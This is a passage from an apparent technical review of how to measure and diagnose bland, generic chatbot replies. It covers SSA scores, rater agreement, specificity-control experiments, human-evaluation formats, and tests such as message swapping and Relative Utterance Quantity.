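| DialoGPT | Free chat | 57% | 39% | 48% | 68% |
| Mitsuku | Free chat | 72% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
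| Cleverbot | Free chat | 68% | 45% | 56% | 66% |
| People | Free chat | 97% | 75% | 86% | 77% |

Because SSA is an average, it can obscure how often a chatbot's replies are generic. A chatbot whose replies always made sense but were never specific would have an SSA of 50%, one point below DialoGPT's. Mitsuku and Cleverbot have the same SSA, but Mitsuku makes sense more often and Cleverbot is more often specific. Studies of generic replies should therefore report sensibleness and specificity separately.

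Specificity alone is also hard to interpret, because step 5 counts nonsense as unspecific. On the fixed messages, DialoGPT's specificity is 30 points lower than people's, and 63% of its sensible replies are specific. If its replies had made sense as often as people's, and the same 63% of the sensible ones had been specific, its specificity would have been 59%, 10 points below people's. By this rough estimate, two thirds of the gap comes from nonsense and one third from blandness.

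The last column is also an imperfect measure of blandness, because it leaves out stock phrases that make no sense in context. These make up 30% of GenericBot's replies.

Adiwardana and colleagues checked SSA by asking other workers whether each reply looked like something a person might say. Across the chatbots and people, SSA explained 96% of the variation in these answers, while sensibleness alone explained 99% and specificity alone 89%. The check therefore supports the sensibleness question more than the specificity question, and an evaluator who asked only about human-likeness might not learn much about blandness.

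Fixed messages and free chat gave similar scores for Meena and DialoGPT but not for Cleverbot, whose specificity was 28% on fixed messages and 45% in free chat. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that Cleverbot could steer a free conversation towards topics it handled well, and that greetings and goodbyes made up a good part of each chat. In about a third of free chats, an early version of Meena began repeating itself towards the end, a fault that testing with fixed messages can't detect.

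### What the raters' agreement allows

Adiwardana and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but works with any number of raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often raters disagree, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Question | Agreement | Alpha |
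| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the reply make sense? | 76% | .42 |
| Is it specific? | 66% | .30 |

Two workers disagreed on specificity 34% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was .30, which means they would have disagreed about 49% of the time by chance, so their judgments were only moderately better than guesses with the same mix of answers. Klaus Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least .667 even for tentative conclusions.

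Raw agreement can be higher for specificity than for sense even when alpha is lower. For XiaoIce, workers agreed on specificity 81% of the time and on sense 77% of the time, but alpha was .40 for specificity and .54 for sense. Only 17% of XiaoIce's replies were specific, so raters who mostly answered "no" would often agree by chance.

One worker's opinion of one reply is therefore weak evidence. Averaging several opinions helps, and if the workers are interchangeable, the reliability of an average of $k$ labels is approximately

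$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

With five workers this gives .78 for sense and .68 for specificity. Raising specificity to .80 would take about ten workers per reply. An evaluator who wants a list of generic replies, for example to train a classifier, therefore needs more labels per reply than one who only wants a percentage.

Percentages over a whole test set are much steadier, because random errors in individual labels largely cancel out. When Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated the same version of Meena seven times, with new replies each time, the SSA had a standard deviation of 2 points on fixed messages and 1 point in free chat. If each system's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of about 6 points between two systems is unlikely to be noise, so noise is very unlikely to explain the 16-point gap between GenericBot and DialoGPT.

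Repeating an evaluation doesn't remove errors that the raters share. If most workers are lenient about what counts as specific, the scores from all seven evaluations will be too high by a similar amount. This matters less when the same pool of workers judges both systems than when an evaluator compares a new score with one from an old paper.

### How instructions change the answer

Li and colleagues gave judges two different sets of instructions in one paper. In the Twitter comparisons described earlier, they told judges to prefer the more specific of two replies, and their best neural system led the plain beam-search model by 0.11 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.14). On different days, seven judges per reply rated the best system alone on a five-point scale for "overall quality of the response in this particular conversation", with no mention of specificity. The mean rating was 3.84.

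The comparison shows that judges could see a difference in specificity when they looked for one, but not that they would have preferred the more specific replies without being told to. The separate rating can't settle this, since Li and colleagues didn't collect one for the plain model, but it does rule out the worry that the system had become more specific by writing replies people found unacceptable. An evaluator could separate noticing specificity from preferring it by giving the same pairs to two groups of judges, one with the instruction and one without.

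Worked examples in the instructions matter too. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, asked workers to rate replies from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and interestingness. The instructions included suggested scores for several answers to "What do you do for work?":

| Reply | Fluency | Coherence | Interestingness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
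| I work. | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| I like pancakes. | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| I work as a teacher. | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"I like pancakes" ignores the question but gets a higher interestingness score than "I work", and the two replies have the same average. Under the SSA rules, "I work" would probably count as sensible but not specific, and "I like pancakes" as neither. A chatbot that moved from bland to irrelevant answers could therefore raise its interestingness score on the first scheme while its SSA fell.

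Adiwardana and colleagues chose these two questions after pilot studies in which extra questions added no information and more subjective ones lowered agreement between judges. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) also tested wordings to find the one that produced the most agreement, and used "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" High agreement is useful, but it doesn't prove that the question measures the right thing, because judges can agree by all preferring the longer reply.

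### Turning specificity up and down

Li and colleagues compared finished systems. See and colleagues varied how specific a single model's replies were, which is a better test of whether people care about specificity. They started with an encoder-decoder model that they had trained on Twitter and then on PersonaChat. With beam search, it often gave replies like "I like all kinds of music".

They controlled specificity in two ways. In weighted decoding, the model stays the same, and the decoder adds a bonus for rare words. For each possible next word $w$, it adds this amount to the score of the reply so far:

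$$\log p(w \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1},S) + a \cdot \text{NIDF}(w)$$

NIDF measures word rarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researcher sets the weight $a$. With $a = 4$, the bonus for the rarest word in the vocabulary is equivalent to making it 55 times as probable ($e^4$). With $a = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, enough to promote a word that makes no sense in the sentence. A negative weight favours common words.

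Conditional training changes the model instead. See and colleagues sorted the training replies into ten equal groups by average NIDF, then continued training the model while feeding the group number to the decoder at every step. The model learns what replies in each group look like, and the user picks a group when the chatbot runs.

The replies to a law student in the earlier NIDF example came from these two methods. The table gives some of them with their settings, plus three new ones:

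| Method | Setting | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted decoding | −5 | Oh |
| | 0 | That sounds like a lot of fun! |
| | 3 | The same compliment, then a question about how long the person has been studying |
| | 7 | I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test |
| Conditional training | Group 0 | Sounds like you are a great person! |
| | Group 2 | So you are a law student? |
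| | Group 8 | That sounds like a rewarding career! |

A weight of 3 adds a reasonable follow-up question, but a weight of 7 produces nonsense. Conditional training produces sensible replies at every setting shown but has a smaller effect, and its reply "That sounds like a rewarding career!" would still suit students of many subjects. See and colleagues also found that replies turn to nonsense at different weights for different messages, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

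In See and colleagues' human study, crowd workers chatted with a system for six turns and then answered questions about the conversation, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4. More than 100 workers tested each of the 28 versions of the model, and some workers chatted with another person for comparison. Workers rated interestingness by answering "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?" They rated engagingness by how much they had enjoyed talking to their chat partner, and humanness by whether they thought the partner was a bot or a person. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically because some workers rated more strictly than others.

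All the specificity settings below also include a control that stops the model repeating itself:

| System | Average NIDF | Interestingness | Engagingness | Humanness | Making sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain beam search | .166 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.71 | 3.35 |
| Repetition control only | .177 | 2.84 | 2.82 | 2.40 | 3.58 |
| Weight −10 | .111 | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.15 | 3.28 |
| Weight −4 | .150 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 2.36 | 3.52 |
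| Weight 4 | .212 | 2.94 | 2.96 | 2.44 | 3.54 |
| Weight 6 | .255 | 2.93 | 2.91 | 2.31 | 3.41 |
| Weight 8 | .404 | 2.49 | 2.39 | 1.80 | 2.87 |
| Conditional training, group 7 | .216 | 2.81 | 2.91 | 2.45 | 3.55 |
| People | .212 | 2.92 | 3.04 | 3.35 | 3.68 |

The scores have standard deviations of about 0.1, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. Workers disliked both extremes, and at the best weight the model's words were about as rare as people's.

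Stopping the repetition raised engagingness by 0.53, while adding specificity with a weight of 4 raised it by only another 0.14. A test of single replies would not have detected the repetition.

Specificity wasn't the only way to make a chatbot engaging. The most engaging version, which scored 2.99, asked a question in about 66% of its replies but had roughly the same NIDF as the model with repetition control only. Extra specificity did little for humanness. At the best weight, the humanness score was 2.44, compared with 2.40 for repetition control only and 3.35 for people, even though the chatbot was nearly as engaging as people.

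The interestingness scores surprised See and colleagues. A weight of 4 raised the score by just 0.10, and conditional training didn't raise it at all. So they ran a second test with conversations from the first. Workers saw two of them side by side, one from a more specific model and one from the model with repetition control only, and chose the more interesting speaker. After removing careless workers, See and colleagues had about 300 judgments for each comparison, with an average kappa of 0.6:

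| More specific model | Share of judgments in its favour |
| --- | --- |
| Weight 6 | 84.1% |
| Weight 4 | 75.5% |
| Conditional training, group 7 | 56.2% |

All three results are statistically significant. See and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast. Interestingness is subjective, so it is hard to get many workers to use the scale in the same way. Workers may also have rated the task, in which two strangers with made-up profiles get to know each other, rather than the chatbot. Conversations between two humans scored only 2.92 out of 4, which fits the second explanation.

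The second test also changed the question from one about the conversation to one about the speaker, and told workers to ignore the other participant, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference came from the side-by-side format. The test also has its own bias. A weight of 6 won more comparisons than a weight of 4, but its replies made less sense and were slightly less engaging in the first study. Judges who are asked only which speaker is more interesting may overlook errors that would bother them in their own conversations.

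The choice of judges also matters. When See and colleagues tried to make replies more relevant to the previous message, they labelled 100 examples themselves and found a setting that made the model less likely to ignore the user. Crowd workers, however, rated the model a slightly worse listener with that setting than without it. See and colleagues suspect that the workers were less tolerant of slight nonsense, and more tolerant of generic remarks, than the researchers themselves were.

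### Which rating methods detect a difference

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested methods of human evaluation in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. They compared the main version of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, with three others. The main version had to write at least 20 tokens per reply, while one of the others had no minimum. Another was much smaller (90 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion), and the last had no training on conversation datasets beyond Reddit.

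Workers judged the systems by choosing between two replies at every turn, by choosing between two complete conversations, by marking each reply of a single system, or by scoring a single system at the end. The table shows how often the main version won on interestingness:

| Main version against | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations | Marks for each reply | Score at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
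| No minimum length | 84% | 85% | 60% | 65% |
| Smaller model | 55% | 59% | 55% | 64% |
| No conversation training | 85% | 59% | 60% | 70% |

No method was best throughout. The first row is the most relevant to generic replies because stock phrases are usually short. Judges who compared replies side by side strongly preferred the version with longer replies, while judges who saw one system at a time barely distinguished between the two. Smith and colleagues think that seeing two replies together makes the difference in length obvious. This makes side-by-side comparison sensitive, but it can easily mislead, since a long bland reply might beat a short specific one. An evaluator could guard against this by comparing replies of similar length.

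Asking people to choose a reply at each turn worked best for comparisons with the model that had no conversation training, whose replies often made less sense. Smith and colleagues suggest that a person in the middle of a conversation notices nonsense more easily than someone reading it afterwards.

The win rates also depend on how the choices are counted. For the turn-by-turn choices, Smith and colleagues left out the opening turn and counted each conversation as a win for the model that won more of the remaining turns. Counting individual turns instead, still without the opening, lowers the 84% to 70%. Both figures are valid, but a paper should state which one it reports.

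With the single-system methods, scores varied so much with the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were available, that Smith and colleagues evaluated all four models at the same time. The score at the end of a conversation also depended more on later turns than on earlier ones, so a chatbot that starts with specific replies and later falls back on stock phrases may get a lower score than one that does the reverse.

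Later studies found varying levels of agreement in side-by-side judgments. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people judged each of 175 pairs of conversations, choosing the system that would satisfy the user more or calling a tie. They agreed only 47% of the time, with a kappa of .19, and 22% of ratings were ties. In *HEART* (2026), 15 people chose between replies by humans and by language models in emotional support conversations, with a kappa of .67. Differences between a human and a model may have been easier to see than differences between two systems, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

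The best method may depend on the quality being judged. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports a pilot study in which people struggled to rank reasonable replies against each other, because a reply either made sense or it didn't. The researchers therefore chose a yes-or-no label. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that experts judging paintings agreed more when comparing than when scoring, especially on vaguely defined qualities. Both results are consistent with using yes-or-no questions for sense and comparisons for interestingness, though this is only suggestive because paintings are very different from chat replies.

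Specificity lies somewhere between the two. Raters can test it fairly concretely by asking whether the reply would fit many other messages, and breaking a judgment into concrete questions can help raters agree. In *TN-Eval* (2025), two raters of therapy notes agreed more when they answered a rubric's questions than when they gave scores on a scale.

### How much genericness is normal

People aren't always specific. Adiwardana and colleagues found that 69% of human replies to fixed messages were specific, and 75% in free chat. They attribute the nonspecific replies to people momentarily lacking ideas, interest or knowledge. A chatbot that was always specific would be unlike anyone in the study, so a sensible target is the human rate. See and colleagues' results support this, because workers liked the model best when its words were about as rare as people's.

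The human rate can vary. Crowd workers wrote the replies to the fixed messages, while the free chats came from 21 Google volunteers who knew they were talking to another person. Either difference could explain the six points. An evaluator should collect human replies to the same messages and mix them with the chatbot's, so that the same judges label both.

Matching the human average isn't enough if the generic replies come in the wrong places. A chatbot could be unspecific 30% of the time by answering "Good, thanks" to every greeting, or by answering "I don't know" to nearly every question about itself. The philosopher Paul Grice offered a way to tell these cases apart in 1975. He proposed that people in conversation cooperate by following certain maxims, and the maxim of quantity has two halves, which Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*,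 quote:

- "Make your contribution as informative as is required"
- "Do not make your contribution more informative than required"

In the maxim, "required" means required for the purpose of the conversation at that point. "Good, thanks" is informative enough as a reply to a greeting, but not to a doctor asking about symptoms. Khayrallah and Sedoc use the maxim to define the fault. "I don't know" breaks it when the system could have given a better answer, as with a question about the colour of grass. An honest "I don't know" is acceptable because the speaker has nothing more to offer. Similarly, Li and colleagues wrote that an occasional stock answer might pass unnoticed, but a chatbot that always gave one could seem "uncooperative".

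The second half of the maxim limits specificity. A person who asks "Do you go get coffee often" doesn't need a list of drinks. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) argues that, in the extreme, too much information breaches a different maxim, the maxim of being clear.

Human judges may penalize replies that say too little but not replies that say too much. Panfili and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, had 23 people talk to the voice assistant Alexa, rate its answers from 1 to 5 and explain their ratings. One participant asked about different kinds of bananas, was told only about red bananas and gave the answer a 2. Another asked about astronomy, heard the whole first paragraph of the Wikipedia article and gave it a 5. Participants complained about too little information but not about too much. Most wanted facts from a machine, so they may have tolerated more detail than they would from a friend,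 but Smith and colleagues also found a preference for longer replies. Relying on ratings alone could therefore make a chatbot's replies more detailed than human ones, so evaluators can use the specificity of human replies to the same messages as an upper limit.

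## Testing which cause is at work

An evaluator who has shown that a chatbot's replies are more generic than people's still has to find the cause, because the fix depends on it. Changing the decoding method is enough to fix a fault in the search for a reply, but a fault in the model or the data requires retraining.

### Four diagnoses

In their 2018 review, Jiang and de Rijke collected three explanations from earlier papers and added over-confidence as a fourth. The last column lists what an evaluator should see if each explanation is right.

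| Diagnosis | Claim | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of variability | The network has no way to represent a choice between different things to say | Repeated samples for one message all mean much the same |
| Unsuitable objective | Choosing the reply with the highest $p(T\|S)$ favours replies that fit everything | Specific replies turn up among the samples but rank below the stock phrase |
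| Weak influence of the message | Too little information from the message reaches the decoder | Swapping the message for another hardly changes a reply's probability |
| Over-confidence | The decoder puts too much probability on a few common words | The words it is surest of are right less often than their probabilities imply |

Researchers proposed a fix for each suspected cause. To address the lack of variability, they gave the decoder an extra random input, but Jiang and de Rijke objected that the variety then comes from that input and the underlying model is no better. To address the unsuitable objective, researchers used maximum mutual information, and to strengthen the message's influence, they added attention heads, which look at several parts of the message at once. For over-confidence, Jiang and de Rijke suggested penalising predictions that are too concentrated, though nobody had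 yet published a test of this on chatbots. They expected each cause to explain part of the problem.

The diagnoses also overlap. Wu and colleagues argue that generic replies arise partly because a message only loosely constrains its replies, so the message's weak influence may be a property of conversation as well as a defect in the network.

### Sampling from the unchanged model

The simplest way to tell whether the model or the search is causing generic replies is to sample randomly from the model. If people say "I don't know" to 2% of the messages and the samples do so at about the same rate, the model has learned the right proportion and the search is exaggerating it. If 30% of the samples are stock phrases, a better search can't fix the whole problem.

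The samples also have to make sense. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, found that DialogBERT soon settled on generic replies under greedy search, so they sampled from it, as its developers had done. On film subtitles with several turns of context, it then had the highest distinct-2 of six models (.220) and the lowest BLEU-2 (3.9 out of 100). A low BLEU score is weak evidence against a chatbot, but random text would also have high distinct-2 and low BLEU-2.

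Testing for lack of variability requires sampling several replies to the same message. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, sampled five replies per conversation from each of three language models at a temperature of 0.7. Five people then counted how many of the five replies differed in meaning. In a second condition, the prompt asked for one reply at a time and required each to differ from the previous ones.

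| Model | Different meanings, independent samples | Different meanings, when asked to differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 1.89 | 3.70 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 2.33 | 4.58 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 2.67 | 4.66 |

The number of coherent replies was about the same in both conditions. So the models could give several different replies to a message, but independent sampling rarely produced them. The lack of variability was in the models' probabilities rather than in what the network can express.

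Lee and colleagues describe the independent samples as varied in wording but similar in meaning. Their human counts don't really show this, since the number of differently worded replies (1.95, 2.45 and 2.92) was nearly as low as the number of replies with different meanings. The temperature of 0.7 may also have reduced variety, because it makes likely replies even likelier. An evaluator who wants to know what the model has learned should sample at a temperature of 1.

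### Shuffling a translation corpus

In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested whether one-to-many data can make a model dull by creating such data from a translation corpus. They took 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs and randomly shuffled the German sentences within a share of them, so an English sentence about fishing quotas might be paired with a German one about airports. They trained the same type of network, an encoder-decoder with attention, on each version of the corpus and on 221,000 exchanges from Cornell Movie-Dialogs.

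The table gives the output's length as a percentage of human text length, and the entropy of the output's words, a measure Zhang and colleagues later called Ent-1.

| Training data | Length | Entropy | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, not shuffled | 98.9% | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| 25% shuffled | 97.9% | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| 50% shuffled | 96.6% | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| 75% shuffled | 92.6% | 9.39 | 17.2 |
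| 100% shuffled | 74.0% | 4.46 | 0.02 |
| Film dialogue | 81.3% | 7.92 | 1.84 |

With more shuffling, the translations became shorter and their words more common and less varied. The dialogue model's replies differed from human text in the same ways. Wei and colleagues conclude that having many plausible targets could be one cause of short and meaningless replies.

The direction of the effect supports them, but its size is a problem because most of it came from shuffling the last 25% of the pairs. Shuffling the first 75% shortened the output by 6.3 percentage points and lowered the entropy by 0.59. Shuffling the rest took off another 18.6 points and 4.93. If the entropies are in bits, as their size suggests, the output was as varied as about 1,000 equally common words with no shuffling, 670 with 75% of the pairs shuffled, and 22 with all of them shuffled.

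This jump makes sense given what the network can still learn. At 75%, a quarter of the English sentences still have their own translations. For each sentence, the right translation and its close variants share about 25% of the probability, while the other 75% is spread over millions of unrelated German sentences, so a correct translation is still the most probable output. At 100%, the English sentence gives no information about the German one. The network can only learn how common German sentences are in general, so the search will return much the same output whatever the input.

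So the big effect appeared only when the source carried no information, which is the extreme case of weak influence of the message. The experiment changes both how many targets are plausible and how much the source reveals about them. Shuffling the whole corpus doesn't reproduce what happens in chat, where "What are you doing on Saturday?" has thousands of plausible replies but nearly all of them are about Saturday. A better design would shuffle sentences only within groups on the same subject, so that each source had many plausible targets but still narrowed down the topic. If length and entropy fell sharply in that experiment, ambiguity would be a much more convincing cause.

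The dialogue model's replies were 81.3% of human length, between the figures for 75% and 100% shuffling. Their entropy was 0.99 below that of the human replies, while the gap was about 0.8 at 75% shuffling and 5.7 at 100%. This could mean that film lines are only loosely connected to the lines before them, which fits the finding that people often fail to pick the true next line. But the dialogue model also had 26 times less training data than the translation model. Training the translation model on 221,000 unshuffled pairs would have shown how much of the gap came from the smaller dataset.

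One of Wei and colleagues' own measurements also counts against treating the fully shuffled model as a copy of a chatbot. They tested how well a linear formula could predict the current position in the sentence from the decoder's hidden state, since a network that tracks position can produce output of the right length. The formula explained 87% of the variation in the unshuffled translation model, 17% in the dialogue model, and 85% in the fully shuffled model, even though the fully shuffled model wrote the shortest output relative to human text. Wei and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

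Stahlberg and colleagues provide better evidence on ambiguity because they left the source sentences intact. They collected several human versions of each output and measured ambiguity as the average number of edits needed to turn one version into another, divided by the average length. Across the translated sentences, this score had a correlation of −.53 with the share of probability the model gave to its 100 best candidates. More ambiguous sentences tended to have flatter distributions, which make it easier for a stock phrase to become the most probable output.

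An evaluator can adapt this to a chatbot by collecting several human replies to each test message and checking whether the chatbot's stock replies cluster on the messages where people's answers differ most. Counting the edits between human replies would probably make almost every message look ambiguous, so comparing their meanings would work better.

### Changing the message

The most direct test for weak influence is to damage the conversation and see whether the model notices. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, trained models on normal conversations and applied ten kinds of damage at test time. They measured how much the perplexity of the human reply rose. A small rise means that the model was making little use of whatever they had destroyed. These are some of the results for DailyDialog:

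| Change to the conversation | Recurrent network | Recurrent network with attention | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (perplexity) | 32.9 | 29.7 | 28.7 |
| First turn removed | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Last turn removed | +5.1 | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| Words shuffled within every turn | +3.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |

Removing the last turn, the message that the model is supposed to answer, raised the transformer's perplexity by only 8%. Over a 14-word reply, about the average length in DailyDialog, this means that the message made the human reply roughly three times as probable. For the recurrent network with attention, the factor is about eight. In one example from Sankar and colleagues, that network answered a shop assistant with "How much is it?" whether or not the words of the conversation were in order.

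These figures look like strong evidence that the models neglect the message, but removing it would also make little difference to any model if people's replies are hard to predict even for someone who has read it. Sankar and colleagues also used a dataset of artificial restaurant bookings, where the right reply follows from the earlier turns. Shuffling those turns raised the perplexity of the recurrent network with attention from 1.06 to about 42. This network can clearly use a conversation when the earlier turns help predict the reply, so much of its insensitivity on DailyDialog may come from the data. The transformer's perplexity rose by only 0.38 in the same test, which suggests that its insensitivity to the order of turns came from the model itself. It was a small model with two layers, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

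Scrambled text is also unlike anything the models saw in training. Swapping in a real message from another conversation avoids this. The evaluator scores each human reply once with its own message and once with a random one, then averages the difference in log-probability across replies.

A failed repair doesn't rule out the cause it was meant to fix, either. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, tested a model with five attention heads. Its distinct-2 was .095 on film subtitles and .170 on Twitter, compared with .086 and .177 for the plain model. However, most of the attention fell on the first few words of the input, which belonged to an earlier turn, so the extra heads may not have strengthened the influence of the message.

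### Is the model over-confident?

A model is over-confident if its probabilities are too high, not just high. Jiang and de Rijke's plots of rising word probabilities can't establish over-confidence on their own, because word probabilities also rise in a model with no errors.

Jiang and colleagues later found that "I" was the first word of 72% of a model's replies to test messages but only 14% of the replies in its training data. They take this as a sign that the model had over-fitted to common first words. But their standard model used greedy search, which always chooses "I" in the Saturday example even though the word has a probability of just 22%. The gap between 14% and 72% could therefore arise even if the model's probabilities were exactly right.

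A proper test compares the model's probabilities with what people wrote. The evaluator runs the model over held-out human replies and collects the positions where it gave its top word a probability of about 90%. If the person wrote that word about 90% of the time, the model is well calibrated, and if only 60% of the time, it is over-confident. The same check at the first position would show whether the model's average probability for "I" is near 14% or near 72%.

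Another approach is to reduce the confidence and see whether the replies improve. Jiang and colleagues used a confidence penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the entropy of the predicted distribution from the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1},S) - \beta H$$

$H$ is high when the probability is spread over many words, so the penalty makes training favour less concentrated predictions. The experiments added the penalty while training an existing model further. On subtitles, distinct-2 was .086 for the original model, .142 after further training in smaller batches without the penalty, and .156 with the penalty. On Twitter, the corresponding figures were .177, .175 and .182. A second version of the penalty, which adds $1/H$ to the loss, scored higher on both datasets, with .186 on subtitles and .187 on Twitter. Over-confidence may therefore explain some of the low variety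 on subtitles, but the original model also seems to have needed more training.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tested several remedies on two datasets. Label smoothing removed many of the very high probabilities that the plain model gave to common words. If over-confidence were the main cause, variety should have risen on both datasets:

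| distinct-2 | DailyDialog | OpenSubtitles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | .094 | .099 |
| Label smoothing | .088 | .131 |
| Confidence penalty | .129 | .127 |
| People | .377 | .432 |

Label smoothing slightly lowered it on DailyDialog. The confidence penalty helped on both but left the models far below people.

Wang and colleagues' method, AdaLabel, sets the target for each word according to how confident the model already is. It scored .235 on DailyDialog, two and a half times the plain model's score. This isn't good evidence for the over-confidence diagnosis, because the test was unsound. Wen and colleagues found that 23% of DailyDialog's test pairs also appear word for word in its training data, as do 34% in the version of OpenSubtitles that Wang and colleagues used. Wen and colleagues removed the duplicates, divided the data again and retrained the models. AdaLabel then scored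 .270 on DailyDialog and a plain transformer scored .254, so most of the advantage disappeared. The plain model scored so much higher than in Wang and colleagues' table that differences in how the two teams trained it probably matter too.

Results from translation suggest that probabilities can also be spread too thinly. In Stahlberg and colleagues' models, the 1,000 best candidates for a sentence together had only about 20% of the probability. Label smoothing, which flattens probabilities, wasn't the cause, because the models were trained without it. The models could still be over-confident about single words, since a sentence of 25 words with a probability of 90% each has a probability of only 7%. A finding about words therefore shouldn't be applied to whole replies without checking.

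### Relative Utterance Quantity

Khayrallah and Sedoc proposed a test aimed directly at "I don't know". They call it Relative Utterance Quantity, or RUQ, after Grice's maxim of quantity. It works like this:

1. Take a message from the training data and the reference reply that a person gave to it.
2. Compute the model's average log-probability per word for the reference reply and for "I don't know."
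3. Record whether the reference reply scored higher.
4. Repeat for every message. RUQ is the percentage of messages on which the reference won.

The test needs no human judges or second model. Khayrallah and Sedoc reason that a model should have learned the replies it was trained on, so it should rank them above a stock phrase.

They trained transformers on DailyDialog, starting with settings designed for translation between languages with little data. They tried many other settings and kept the model with the best METEOR score against several human references. They did the same with an entropy-filtered version of DailyDialog, which leaves out messages paired with many different replies and replies paired with many different messages. Crowd workers rated each model's replies to 100 messages on the five-point scales described earlier.

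| Model | RUQ, training data | RUQ, test data | Coherence | Interestingness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DailyDialog, before tuning | 28.5% | 12.2% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| DailyDialog, after tuning | 95.3% | 35.7% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered, before tuning | 37.9% | 15.5% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered, after tuning | 89.2% | 30.7% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| People | – | – | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The filter partly tests whether one-to-many data cause safe replies. Before tuning, it raised RUQ by 9 points, but "I don't know" still scored higher than the reference reply on 62% of training messages. Tuning alone raised RUQ by 67 points on the unfiltered data. Either the filter leaves a lot of ambiguity in the data, or the poor settings mattered more than the ambiguity did.

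Tuning on the unfiltered data more than tripled RUQ and raised coherence by 0.3, but interestingness rose by only 0.1, which could easily be noise with 100 messages. Tuning also made replies more varied, raising the share of distinct word pairs from .103 to .180, but people didn't like them any better. In a separate comparison on 480 messages, judges chose the tuned model 36.5% of the time and the untuned one 36.3%, and called the rest ties. The model that people found most interesting had a lower training RUQ than the model tuned on unfiltered data.

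Memorising probably explains much of the rise in RUQ and much of the variety in the replies of Csaky and colleagues' overfitted model. A model that had instead learned the true range of human answers might fail the test. In the Saturday example, a perfect model gives "Seeing my sister" a probability of 0.4% and "I don't know" 2%, so the stock phrase scores higher even when scores are divided by length.

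The tuned model's settings are also consistent with memorising. It used no ordinary dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorising, while the untuned model had a rate of 0.4. Khayrallah and Sedoc chose the settings by METEOR score, which may also have favoured memorising, because METEOR rewards overlap with human replies and many test pairs are copies of training pairs. Wen and colleagues found that such copies can greatly raise a similar score, BLEU-2. Their model scored about 34 on the original DailyDialog test set and about 8 after they removed the near-duplicates.

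The duplicates also affect the RUQ scores for the test data. If 23% of the test pairs are copies and the models score on them as they do on the training data as a whole, the untuned model's RUQ on new messages would be about 7% and the tuned model's about 18%. On this rough estimate, tuning helped with new messages, but "I don't know" still won on four out of five.

RUQ's use of averages also favours long reference replies. If "I don't know" is four units long, including the end symbol, and has a probability of 2%, its typical probability per unit is about 38%. A 15-unit reference reply can exceed that figure even if its total probability is only about 0.00004%. A beam search that compares total probabilities would rank the stock phrase far above the reference reply, so a high RUQ doesn't guarantee specific output.

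A low RUQ on training data is more informative than a high one, because it shows that the model's probabilities favour the stock phrase even on familiar messages. Khayrallah and Sedoc also plotted the scores word by word and found that "I don't know" had a fairly high score from the start, although in some models its lead grew towards the end. The snowball effect may therefore contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation.

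### Which test to run first

Before running any of these tests, the evaluator should remove test pairs that also occur in the training data. Sampling should be tested first because it needs no training and can show that changing the decoding method is enough to fix the generic replies.

1. **Sample at a temperature of 1.** Draw about 20 replies to each of 100 messages, and have people label them for sense and specificity along with human replies to the same messages. If the samples make sense and are about as specific as the human replies, but beam search gives stock phrases, the cause is the search. If the samples are varied but make no sense, the model is a poor fit, and if they are generic too, the cause is the model or the data.
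2. **Swap the messages.** Score held-out human replies with the right message and with a random one. If the difference is small, show people the same replies and ask them to pick out the right message. If people can do it, the model is neglecting the message. If they can't, the data don't connect messages and replies closely enough.
3. **Compute RUQ on training data and on new messages.** Low scores on both, together with a training loss that is still falling, suggest that the model needs more training or better settings. A high score on training data and a low one on new messages suggests memorising, and more data may help. If the new messages also draw very different answers from different people, some of the shortfall is ordinary ambiguity, which no amount of training will remove.
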